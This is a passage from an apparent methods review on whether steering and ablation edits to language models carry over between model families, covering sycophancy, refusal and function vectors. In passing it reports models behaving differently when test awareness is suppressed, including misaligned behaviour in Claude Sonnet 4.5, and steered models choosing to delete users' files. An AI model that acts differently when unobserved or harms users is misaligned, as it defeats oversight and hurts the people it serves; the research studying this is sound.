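These percentages count combinations of a model and a task, so they don't give the share of models in which a method works. They are also biased upward, because the search for the best function vector uses the same 50 word pairs that provide the score. For a model with 32 layers, that search covers about 2,000 settings of layer, strength and number of heads. Even so, about a quarter of the model-task combinations never passed half of the five-example accuracy.

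With default settings, only a fifth of the combinations passed 90 percent, but more than half did after a search over settings (first two rows). So in many cases where the method seemed not to work, it needed different settings. For example, much of the earlier work used GPT-J, where two of its 448 heads were nearly enough for naming capitals. Mistral 7B needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect, and the results kept improving up to 512. Someone who used the GPT-J settings on Mistral would have reported no effect, even though using more heads would have produced a good one.

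The variation that remains after the search follows no obvious pattern. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors worked better on average in models trained further after pretraining, such as chat models, but task vectors tended to work worse in them. Da Silva and colleagues also compared design choices such as vocabulary size and the number of layers and heads, and found none that predicted failure.

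These results are weak evidence about reversals. A model given one word and no examples rarely does the task even without a vector, so adding one can't lower its performance much.

### One task, six models

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) looked more closely at fewer models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. It used a simpler kind of function vector, the difference of means between prompts with 15 correct examples and prompts with 15 incorrect ones, and tested it on 12 tasks.

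The study covers 4,032 transfers, each within a single model. For each task, Nadaf wrote eight prompt wordings, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =", and applied the vector from one wording to prompts that used another. The total comes from 56 ordered pairs of wordings for each of 12 tasks in six models.

Changing the wording had a fairly small effect, often much smaller than that of changing the model. In the base Llama model, accuracy on antonyms was 0.738 when the vector came from the same wording and 0.744 when it came from a different one. Among the nine tasks that worked in this model, the largest drop in accuracy was 0.18, for translating English into Spanish.

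| Accuracy with a function vector | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a plural | 0.845 (Llama base) | 1.000 (Gemma tuned) |
| Giving an antonym | 0.738 (Llama base) | 0.880 (Gemma tuned) |
| Naming a capital city | 0.240 (Mistral base) | 0.982 (Gemma tuned) |
| Capitalizing a word | 0.030 (Mistral base) | 0.865 (Gemma tuned) |
| Naming a word's category ("dog" → "animal") | 0.085 (Llama base) | 0.902 (Gemma base) |
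| Reversing a word | 0.028 (Llama base) | 0.393 (Gemma tuned) |

Function vectors would seem to generalize across these families if tested only on plurals, but not if tested only on word categories. A model's family doesn't reliably predict the effect size either. On word categories, the base Llama model reached 0.085 and its instruction-tuned version 0.413.

The table shows accuracies after steering, though, not changes from the unsteered model, so part of the spread reflects what the models could already do. Within each model, steering tended to work on the tasks the model did well without steering or examples, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.87. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vectors redirect abilities a model already has. On that view, a function vector fails for word categories in the base Llama model at least partly because the model is bad at that task.

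Steering lowered accuracy below the unsteered level in at most 1 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence against reversals than it appears, because Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and strengths, including strengths too low to change much. A vector that did harm at nearly every setting would still count as harmless if one setting left accuracy unchanged.

### Side effects in two models

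The studies so far scored each method on the behaviour it was meant to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) also measured side effects in *SteeringControl*. They applied five steering methods to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to make the models answer harmful requests, reduce hallucination (made-up or unsupported statements), or reduce social bias. After steering a model toward one of these aims, they tested it on all the other behaviours, including ten that they never targeted, such as sycophancy, moral judgement and talking about itself as if it were human.

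They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

effectiveness = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 and one that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 both close half of their gap to 1.0, although the second gains three times as many points. Whether two models respond equally can therefore depend on the scale used to measure the effect.

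The methods ranked similarly in both models. Ablating a difference-of-means direction was most effective on the targeted behaviours but had the largest side effects. A variant that sets the component along the direction to its average on the contrasting prompts, instead of to zero, was less effective but had notably smaller side effects. This is a modest generalization about which method to choose, and it can hold even when the size of the effect doesn't carry over.

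The models differed more in which behaviours responded to steering. Steering barely reduced made-up facts in Qwen, and reduced them slightly more in Llama. Steering against explicit bias, measured by agreement with toxic statements about social groups, worked better in Qwen. Siu and colleagues attribute such differences to the geometry of the two models' representations, but they didn't test this, and with one model per family they couldn't separate the effect of family from that of other differences between the models.

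Side effects were larger on social behaviours such as sycophancy than on the factual and reasoning tests that earlier studies of refusal had mostly used to check for damage. An edit can therefore show equally little damage in two models on those tests and still affect their other behaviours differently. Comparing total side effects can also miss these differences, since two models with the same total could have shifted in opposite directions on any given behaviour.

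### Ablations that change nothing

If ablating a direction doesn't change a behaviour, the model may not use that direction for it, or the behaviour may already have been absent.

This second possibility is a problem for the pain ablation, which changed nothing in 24 of 25 models. *The Pain Axis* tested it on 100 conversations in which the user insulted, manipulated or dismissed the model. In the main runs, the researchers ablated the direction in the weights and confirmed that the component along it fell to zero. But the unedited models mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no feelings, so there was no distress to remove. As the researchers acknowledge, the result only shows that the edit doesn't change this starting behaviour. It shouldn't be counted as evidence that the 24 models respond alike.

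The exception is Gemma 2 2B, the smallest instruction-tuned model in the study, and its result is easier to interpret. Before the edit, it treated the user's hostility as a joke in none of the 100 conversations. Removing the main pain direction raised this to 17, and removing two versions of it together raised it to 26. Removing a direction for fear, a direction for negative emotion or a random direction never had this effect, so it seems to be real and specific to the pain direction.

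The capitulation ablation doesn't have the same problem, because the models did abandon correct answers before the edit. Aamir and Bin Adil also measured the quality of each direction before removing it. They set aside one question at a time, computed the direction from the rest, and measured how far along it the model's activations lay just before its reply. The score is the probability that a random case where the model gave in lies further along the direction than a random case where it held firm.

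| Model | Quality of direction | Gave in before ablation | Change after ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only removing the best direction had a clear effect, preventing about a quarter of the wrongly abandoned answers. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the further a direction exceeds their minimum of 0.70, the more likely its removal is to have an effect. They add that the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B detected capitulation better than chance, so a researcher who required only statistical significance would have accepted it.

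The idea is plausible, and the check is useful because it needs no edit, but three models are weak evidence for it. The estimates don't consistently follow quality, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has the worst direction but the second-largest fall. Its interval also includes −4.8, so it may have responded as strongly as Qwen2.5-7B. The quality scores have no intervals, and each is based on only 61 to 84 questions. Qwen2.5-14B would have been a good test. Its direction scored 0.720, so the rule predicts little or no effect, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that ablation to stay within their budget.

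The Llama result is more informative, even though the software made the model repeat itself in 13 percent of replies both with and without the edit. Its interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points. The changes in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B differ by 6.2 points, with a combined interval of about 1.3 to 11.1, so the ablation very probably has less effect in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B.

The quality check also limits which models the edit can be used on. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a capitulation direction in eight models, and none of the five with 3 billion parameters or fewer had one that reached 0.70.

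### Edits to stored facts

The effect of editing stored facts depends on the number of edits as well as the model. ROME succeeded with single edits in GPT-2 XL and failed over long runs of edits in two Llama models. Because both the model and the number of edits changed, this doesn't show that Llama is harder to edit. AlphaEdit's results varied between model families in the *ALOE* experiments, which is better evidence that the model matters.

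A low success rate after many edits is also ambiguous. The editor may have failed to store the new facts, or the accumulated changes may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer anything. To tell these apart, a comparison between architectures has to include success on the edited facts, answers about unrelated facts, and general ability, each measured after several different numbers of edits.

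### Consistent direction, different strength

Some results look regular across models. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, report that stronger steering produced steadily larger shifts in Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. At layer 35 in four models, preference for a target answer rose by 0.49 to 0.72 per unit of steering strength.

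These numbers are too unreliable to use. One of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, has only 32 layers, but the paper lists results for its layers 35 and 62. The four slopes average 0.61, but the abstract gives a mean of 0.702. The caption of another table still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results".

Much better evidence comes from the pain study, where the researchers added the direction as well as removing it. They gave 25 models from five families 50 neutral prompts about things like putting an object in a drawer, each ending in "I feel:". In each model they steered at a layer where the vector was about 0.6 times as long as the residual stream, so that a given strength would change the activations by roughly the same proportion in every model. As the strength increased, all 25 models expressed vague discomfort, then worthlessness and failure, and finally produced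 repetitive or nonsensical text. A second version of the direction, computed from more rigidly worded sentences, gave very similar results in 23 of the models.

The models differed in how much steering they tolerated. Some produced gibberish at a strength of 1, others only at 2 or 3. Comparing them only at a strength of 1 would have shown distress in some models and gibberish in others, which might have suggested that the edit doesn't generalize. The wording also varied, with "pain" and "hurt" appearing in 9.9 percent of the instruction-tuned models' outputs but only 0.8 percent of the base models', although other expressions of despair were much more common.

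*The Pain Axis* also measured a side effect of steering in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The steered models were told to press one of two buttons. One would relieve the model's pain but do some harm, such as deleting the user's files, and the other did nothing. Steering with the pain direction led to more harmful choices than steering with random directions of the same length in all 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of harm at each model size. The increases ranged from 4 to 39 points, and only the smallest could easily be due to chance.

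Results were less uniform with another pair of buttons, which let the model either relieve its pain or give the user a much more helpful answer. Steering raised the share of choices for relief from 2.7 to 40.9 percent in the 72-billion-parameter model and from 0.2 to 6.7 percent in the 32-billion one, but lowered it from 21.8 to 15.6 percent in the 7-billion one. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these changes, and the largest model was steered slightly more strongly. Steering along random directions also raised the largest model's share to 28.4 percent, so much of its increase is unrelated to pain.

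The models' different rates without steering may explain part of the contrast. The two larger models almost never chose relief over helping the user, so their rates could hardly fall. The smallest model chose relief about a fifth of the time, so its rate could rise or fall.

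## Stating exactly what is claimed to generalize

The effects of the pain direction generalize across the three sizes of Qwen2.5 for some pairs of buttons but not others, so the claim that "the edit generalizes" must specify the pair before anyone can test it.

"This edit reduces sycophancy" has the same problem. It leaves out the model, the prompts and how the edit was built, and "sycophancy", the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) steered models separately along directions for agreeing with users who are wrong, agreeing with users who are right, and praising the user. Steering along the first direction barely changed agreement with users who were right, and steering along the praise direction had no measurable effect on either kind of agreement. Someone who tested an edit only on flattery could truthfully report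 less sycophancy even if the model accepted false statements as readily as before.

### The effect in one model

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) fills in most of these gaps. It tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 questions, each of which states the user's opinion and offers two answers, one matching that opinion. Gemma had a 93 percent bias toward option A, so each question appears twice with the answers swapped, for 600 prompts in all. The score for a prompt is

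score = log p(answer matching the user's opinion) − log p(other answer)

and the effect is the average score with steering minus the average without it. A negative effect means less sycophancy. The paper also reports the change in the share of prompts on which the model prefers the matching answer. Before steering, that share was 59.7 percent in Gemma and 84 percent in Qwen.

In general, for an edit e, an outcome Y, a model m and a set of prompts P,

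τ(e, Y; m, P) = E[Y(m with e)] − E[Y(m)]

E is the average over unlimited prompts of the kind in P and unlimited replies to each. If the claim is about a recipe for making the edit rather than one finished vector, the average should also cover many versions of the edit, each built from fresh data.

The choice of Y can change whether an edit appears to increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose three prompts score 0.2, 0.2 and −3 before an edit and −0.1, −0.1 and −1 after it. The share of prompts on which the model prefers the user's opinion falls from two thirds to zero, but the average score rises from −0.87 to −0.40. The edit therefore reduced sycophancy by the first measure and increased it by the second. Two researchers who used different measures on two models could report opposite effects even if the edit changed both models in the same way.

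### When a result carries over

This definition adapts one from König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, a paper about changes to training, not edits to finished models. Their "treatment" is something like adding mathematical texts to the training data. Its effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for one particular training recipe. A result from one recipe carries over to another if and only if the effect is the same in both, and they treat recipes from two different families as a special case. For edits, the condition becomes

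τ(e, Y; m, P) = τ(e, Y; m′, P)

The definitions transfer easily to interpretability-based edits, but the paper's evidence about how often effects differ comes from training. That evidence is at least a warning for edits, because König and colleagues report that training effects can vary substantially between model families, and that conclusions about which data to train on can reverse when other training settings change.

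König and colleagues worry about extrapolation because hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model twice to see what one change does. Most edits cost far less, so anyone with a model's weights can measure the effect in that model and shouldn't rely on a result from another one. Generalizing from other models matters when the weights are secret, the model doesn't exist yet, or there are too many models to test.

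Pooling families can also mislead. An average effect over many recipes applies to a given recipe only if it equals that recipe's own effect. On Abdelnabi and Salem's hypothetical tasks, suppressing test awareness changed compliance by −16.7 points in QwQ, −5.4 in Distill-Qwen and +30.5 in Qwen3. The average, +2.8 points, describes none of the three well.

### Four ways in which the target can differ from the test

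Political scientists have the same difficulty with experiments on people. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, discuss an experiment from 2015 in which canvassers in Miami held ten-minute conversations on people's doorsteps. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months. The experiment measured

E over P of [Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c)]

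where P is the group of people studied, T is 1 for people who had the conversation and 0 for those who didn't, Y is the survey response, and c is the setting. A campaign that wants to copy the method cares about a different quantity:

E over P\* of [Y\*(T\* = 1, c\*) − Y\*(T\* = 0, c\*)]

The stars mark the target's version of each element. The campaign may be talking to other people, with less skilled canvassers, in another city, hoping to change what people do and not only how they answer surveys. Egami and Hartman point out that no experiment is valid for every possible target, so it makes sense to ask about external validity only after someone has named a target.

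| Dimension | Canvassing | Edits to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | Miami voters who took part, or all adults in Florida | The models tested, or the models that the claim is about |
| Treatments | Canvassers from an established organization, or new recruits | The edit as the researchers built and tuned it, or as someone else would |
| Outcomes | Answers to a survey, or behaviour | A choice between two options, or free-form replies |
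| Contexts | Miami in 2015, or another place and year | The test prompts, or the prompts that users write |

Fafuła's thousands of decisions per model are plenty for measuring an effect in that model. But for a claim about populations of models, the sample size is two, the number of edited models. A common mistake is to use the number of decisions instead.

An example from the third row is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which steered three models with a sycophancy direction and measured the result on questions with two lettered options. Some results seemed to show that steering toward sycophancy reduced it, but the steering had also pushed the models toward one answer letter. Steering only the model's own turn in the conversation removed this push. SmolLM3-3B and Tülu 3 8B then showed a small effect in the expected direction, and OLMo 3 showed no effect in that direction. Open-ended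 prompts didn't have the problem, so a claim based on lettered options may have the wrong sign for free-form replies.

The dimensions can also interact. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) built one vector from sycophancy about facts and another from sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, each vector worked about as well on the other kind of prompt as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the factual vector could move the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, but the opinion vector could move it by only 11. The opinion vector could move the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual vector could move it by only 19. Someone who tested only Gemma and assumed Llama was the same would have wrongly concluded that the kind of prompt doesn't matter in Llama. Testing many kinds of prompt in one model and many models on one kind of prompt is therefore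 not enough to support a claim about both.

The terminology differs between fields. Egami and Hartman count all four dimensions as external validity. König and colleagues use that term for generalization to other recipes and call a mismatch in the treatment or the outcome a problem of construct validity. A paper that reports checking external validity may therefore cover only one row of the table.

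### Size and sign

Egami and Hartman distinguish effect-generalization, which carries over the magnitude of an effect, from sign-generalization, which carries over only its direction. Deciding whether an edit is worth its side effects requires the magnitude. The direction can be enough to test a theory, such as the claim that a certain vector makes models more willing to please. Sign-generalization also requires weaker assumptions, so they suggest it as a compromise when effect-generalization isn't feasible.

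A claim that an edit's effect is the same size in two models needs a margin, such as "the two effects differ by less than 5 points", because with enough data nearly any two models would differ a little. A claim that the effects have the same sign also needs a margin. Effects of +1 and −1 point have opposite signs but differ by only 2 points, and hardly anyone would care about such a reversal.

A sensible solution is to choose the smallest effect that would matter, d, before looking at the data. An effect above d then counts as an increase, one below −d as a decrease, and anything between as negligible. Fafuła's reversal depends heavily on this choice, because Gemma's confidence fell by only 0.008. With d = 0.005 the result is a sign reversal, and with d = 0.02 it is an increase in Qwen and no meaningful effect in Gemma. (These are estimates, so deciding between the two also takes a statistical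 test.)

The sign of an effect depends less than its size on how the effect is scaled. Siu and colleagues' measure, the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves, can change which of two models has the larger effect, but it can't turn an increase into a decrease. The three-prompt example is different because it averages two different things instead of just rescaling an average.

### One claim at four strengths

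Suppose the edit subtracts a sycophancy direction at the middle layer, with a strength set by a published rule. The direction is computed separately in each model as a difference of means from a published set of prompts. The outcome is the share of the 600 prompts in *Playing Devil's Advocate* on which the model prefers the user's opinion, and d is 5 points. "This edit reduces sycophancy" could then mean any of the following.

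| Strength | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This model | The edit lowers the share by more than 5 points in Gemma 2 27B | A smaller fall, or a rise, when someone rebuilds the edit and measures it precisely |
| This family | It does so in every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model | One such model in which it doesn't |
| Most current chat models | It does so in more than half of the models on a stated list | Failure in at least half of the list, or in enough of a random sample from it |
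| Any transformer | It does so in every transformer language model | One transformer in which it doesn't |

The family claim covers every model in the family, so a single exception refutes it. One exception wouldn't refute a claim about the family's average, but that claim would be less useful to someone running a particular model.

The claim about most chat models can be true despite many exceptions, but it needs a list of models to count, and there is no standard one. Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers have no clear principles for what makes a sample of language models representative, so they find it hard to specify the population a study is about. The choice of list can determine whether the claim is true. If 25 of the 40 models on a list were fine-tuned versions of Qwen, an edit that worked only in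 Qwen would work in "most models". Counting families instead, or weighting models by how many people use them, would give a different result.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) illustrates the difference between the first and third claims. It reports an edit to a small part of the weights, chosen with interpretability methods, to correct failures of AI agents. In Qwen, the edit met every criterion in all three repetitions. It cut "burden", the paper's measure of failure, by 84 to 86 percent and left scores on 50 general test items essentially unchanged. In Gemma and Nemo, the same recipe led to what the paper calls "unconditional collapse". In OLMo-3 it eroded behaviour that the model should have kept, and in Phi-4 the results were unstable around the pass mark. The repetitions are good evidence that the edit works in that Qwen model, but they don't support the claim that it works in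 most families, because it succeeded in only one of the five tested.

The claim about any transformer is false, because a transformer with random weights has no tendency to side with the user for the edit to reduce. A defender would presumably reply that the claim covers only models that are sycophantic and have a good direction for sycophancy. The claim might then read "any transformer that sides with the user on more than half of the prompts and has a direction that detects sycophancy with a score of at least 0.70", borrowing Aamir and Bin Adil's threshold. This narrower claim is more useful because someone with a new model can check whether it meets the conditions before editing it. A single model that meets them but that the edit doesn't make less sycophantic would refute the claim.

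Claims of reversal also vary in strength. The claim that abliteration has opposite effects on confidence in the Gemma and Qwen families is stronger than the same claim about only Fafuła's two models. Testing the claim about families requires several models from each, especially since Abdelnabi and Salem found a reversal within the Qwen line.

### A working edit and a shared mechanism

All four versions are about what the edit does. A successful edit is weak evidence about the underlying mechanism, even in one model. People often go further and conclude that the models share a mechanism, which is a separate claim, for example that each has a sycophancy direction that does the same job.

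*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a behaviour that didn't reside at a particular location in a model, even though editing that location gave what looked like the strongest possible evidence that it did. Sycophancy edits can be similarly misleading. According to the review of earlier work in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for doubtful or scrutinizing personas reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 percent as much as a vector built for that purpose. Yet the two kinds of vector pointed in largely unrelated directions. If unrelated directions can both reduce sycophancy, the success of one doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

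An edit can also fail in a model that shares the mechanism, perhaps because the edit was too weak or the behaviour was already rare. A reversal therefore refutes the claim that the edit lowers sycophancy in both models, but the two may still produce sycophancy in the same way.

"The same mechanism" is itself ambiguous. Trott lists five things that components of two models might have in common:

- their function
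- their position in the network
- the point in training at which they appear
- their relations to other components
- their geometry in weight or activation space

Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in small Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same time in nearly all of them, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably. The models therefore share the heads' function but only partly share their position. If a refitted edit works in two models, that supports, at most, the claim that the edited components have similar functions.

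### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often blur such distinctions. They analyze refusal using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question.

- Association: do certain activations predict whether the model will refuse? If so, one can read refusal off that layer, but the model may not use those activations to decide.
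- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? The effect τ belongs here. It supports a claim about the tested conditions.
- Counterfactual: for one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, which change to the activations would have made the model refuse? An answer applies to that one run and not to other prompts.

Evidence for one claim on the list doesn't support the claims below it. Successful steering, for example, shows that a vector is what they call a control handle, but it doesn't show whether the model itself uses that vector as a variable for the concept. To make that more plausible, a researcher would have to show that the vector works on other kinds of prompts, affects little else, and combines predictably with other interventions.

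Joshi and colleagues studied how common such gaps are in 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared the kind of evidence behind each claim with the kind its wording suggests. In 53.5 percent of cases (interval 44 to 63), the wording could suggest more than the method supports. Typically, researchers intervene on some components and then call them "the circuit" for a task.

The percentage is a rough estimate. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main classification under human oversight. When the same model repeated it with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9 percent. Seven language models agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Hedges such as "may encode" didn't count in a paper's favour. The word "encodes" is a particular problem because the survey treats it as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist at the end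 of the same paper treats it as an association.

Joshi and colleagues say that 47 to 54 percent is the more robust range, and that nobody should cite their survey as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The survey also doesn't count how many papers extend a result to untested models. Their checklist is more relevant to that question, since its last item is to state what a result applies to "and not beyond". Their example is a result about English grammar in GPT-2 small, which authors shouldn't extend to larger models.

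### The pragmatic objection

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that interpretability should measure its progress by success on well-chosen tasks, and that whether a method has found the model's true variables matters much less. A good "proxy task" is one where success would make you believe you were closer to the goal you care about.

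Their main example is an edit to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8 percent of the time. The edit exposed a problem with the tests even though no one could fully explain how the model works.

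Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite factual edits that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and steering vectors that become badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. In their view, causal theory can identify the assumption a method depends on, so researchers know what to check before using it elsewhere.

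The two sides are closer than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn that a method can overfit to its proxy, and they advise testing it on different data. Both papers cite the same kind of failure, in which detectors built on sparse autoencoders (a method for splitting activations into simpler features) did poorly on unfamiliar data. Nanda and colleagues use it to show that proxy tasks expose weak methods, while Joshi and colleagues treat it as an example of what happens when the training data don't identify the right features.

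The pragmatic view seems mostly right for claims about one model. If an edit reliably does what its users need on prompts like the ones they will meet, they can use it without knowing why it works. This view is much less convincing as a reason to expect the same result in other models. When Abdelnabi and Salem suppressed a very similar kind of test awareness, harmful compliance rose only in Qwen3, where promoting awareness also raised it slightly. An auditor who applied the Sonnet method to a new model couldn't assume that any increase in bad behaviour came from reduced test awareness.

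Causal theory doesn't yet fill this gap either. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their framework's predictions in advance. For now, the best evidence that an edit works in a second model is a test in that model or, if that is impossible, tests in many similar models.

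## Making an edit comparable between models

To test an edit in a second model, researchers usually have to build a new version of it, either by repeating the fitting procedure on that model or by transferring the direction from the first. Either way, they must choose the prompts, orientation, layer, token positions and strength. A poor choice of any of these can produce a false reversal or hide a real one.

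### Prompts and orientation

It is best to compute the direction from the same prompts in every model, formatted in that model's own chat format. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) does this for seven behaviours in four chat models. For sycophancy, it uses the same 900 examples to compute the direction in each model, another 300 to help choose the settings, and a final 300 to measure the effect.

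The same prompts can still define different concepts if the labels depend on how each model behaves. Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction for "unknown" by comparing trivia questions that a model never got right in six attempts with questions it got right at least once. On the questions they never got right, Qwen declined to answer in 92 percent of cases and Gemma in only 68 percent. The rest were wrong answers, so Gemma's direction had more to do with being wrong than Qwen's did. Labels that don't depend on the model avoid this problem, but they aren't always possible, because a behaviour like giving in to an objection exists only in a model's own replies.

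Each model's direction also has to come from enough prompts. A check that takes little compute is to recompute the direction from random subsets of the prompts and compare the results by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In an informal test described in bamdad's blog post *Same recipe, different curves*, directions for formality were fairly stable in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with average cosines of 0.97 and 0.83. In Mistral-7B, with somewhat smaller subsets, the cosines were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so a direction computed only once could have had either sign.

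A vector's orientation is which way along its line counts as positive. A difference of means has an orientation because the researcher decides which group to subtract. Some other methods find the line along which activations vary most, so v and −v are equally valid results. Even vectors with a defined orientation can follow opposite conventions. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the standard sycophancy vector points toward sycophancy and reduces it at negative strengths, while vectors for critical personas reduce it at positive strengths.

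Researchers should use the labels to orient each direction, so that examples of the behaviour lie further along it than other examples. If they instead use the edit's effect, flipping every direction that lowers the behaviour when added, they can never observe an on-target reversal.

Ablation doesn't have this problem, because its formula, h − (r̂·h) r̂, gives the same result for r̂ and −r̂. So a flipped direction can't explain why abliteration has opposite effects on stated confidence in Gemma and Qwen.

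### Layer and token positions

Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer number means little by itself. Raj converts it to a fraction of the model's depth:

depth = layer number / (number of layers − 1), counting layers from 0

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, steered at layer 20 in both Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. Layer 20 is at a relative depth of 0.80 in the small model and 0.49 in the large one. This is not a problem for their aim of comparing steering methods within each model, but any difference between the two models could be due to the difference in depth.

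Equal depth doesn't guarantee that an edit works equally well in different models, though. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, added each model's own refusal direction at three depths and recorded the highest share of harmless prompts the model refused at any strength of the edit. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 100 percent at depths of 0.25 and 0.5 and 6 percent at 0.75. In Qwen2.5-72B it was zero at 0.25 and 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.75. A test at only one of these depths would not have shown that the edit works in both models.

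The alternative is to search for the best layer in every model the same way and measure the effect on new data. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models toward concepts such as Paris. When they steered two thirds of the way through each model at a fixed relative strength, the share of concepts that passed their tests varied erratically between 25 and 88 percent. After they searched over layers and strengths, the share was between 71 and 100 percent, and the best layer was about 80 percent of the way through every model.

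The rule used to choose a layer can hide reversals. Raj looks for the layer where adding the direction raises the behaviour most compared with subtracting it, so this rule can't select a layer where the direction works backwards. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) choose the layer where a classifier best predicts the behaviour, which doesn't favour either sign. But their rule selected layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 78 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version, and little computation remains after layer 78 for an edit to influence. To test for reversal, it seems best to report results at several fixed depths as well as at the chosen layer.

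The choice of token positions also needs a rule. Armstrong and colleagues add the direction at every position, while Raj starts at the boundary between the instruction and the answer. An edit at one token is much weaker than an edit of the same nominal strength at 200. A rule like "the last five tokens" is risky because chat formats insert different markers there, so the five tokens might include part of the user's request in one model but not in another. Raj's boundary has a similar meaning in every model.

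### Strength

The simplest way to put strengths on a common scale is to divide the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations it is added to:

relative strength = |α| × length of v / typical length of h at that layer

In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, v has length 1 and activations in Qwen have a length of about 430, so a raw strength of 60 is a relative strength of 60/430 = 0.14. The study used a raw strength of only 2 in Llama to get the same relative strength, which implies that Llama's activations have a length of about 14.

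| Raw strength | Relative strength in Qwen | Relative strength in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 0.14 | 4.2 |

Using 60 in both models would add a vector four times as long as Llama's activations to those activations, and the output would almost certainly be nonsense. Using 2 in both would hardly affect Qwen. According to the paper, Qwen's activations are so long because the researchers loaded the model in a compressed 4-bit format. This is surprising, since compression is supposed to leave activations roughly unchanged, but the calculation is the same whatever the cause.

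Such gaps are common. *Playing Devil's Advocate* needed strengths of around 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. The paper attributes the difference mostly to different conventions for the length of the vectors, but its formula divides by that length, so it is more likely that Gemma's activations are longer.

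Raw strengths can also create false trends. When Wu and colleagues used one raw strength and one layer for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, steering seemed to work better in larger models. The length of the added vector ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the length of the activations, with no clear relation to model size. The trend disappeared when they used relative strengths. It also disappeared when they corrected only the choice of layer and strength, or only the outcome measure, so it depended on several poor choices at once. Their corrected estimate still allows for a moderate increase with model size.

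One typical activation length per layer is usually accurate enough. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured activation lengths on about 5,900 question–answer pairs in eight models. From the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of these lengths was at most 15 percent of the mean.

Edits of equal relative strength can still disturb models by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama and Qwen at a relative strength of 0.1 but used 0.01 for Gemma, whose activations at that layer are far longer. One possible reason is that a few huge coordinates account for most of the length of Gemma's activations but have little effect on its computations. An edit that is small relative to the whole activation could then be large relative to the part that matters.

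An edit's strength can also be measured against the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that also processes images, frightening and neutral scenes differ by a vector about one seventh as long as a typical activation. A relative strength of 1 would therefore push about seven times as far as the difference the vector is meant to represent. But vectors of natural size did very little in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, where the effective vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

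No single scale is clearly right, so a comparison should report relative strength, the multiple of the natural difference, and the change in predictions on neutral text. If the effect has opposite signs in the models on all three scales, a mismatch in strength is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Curves and random directions

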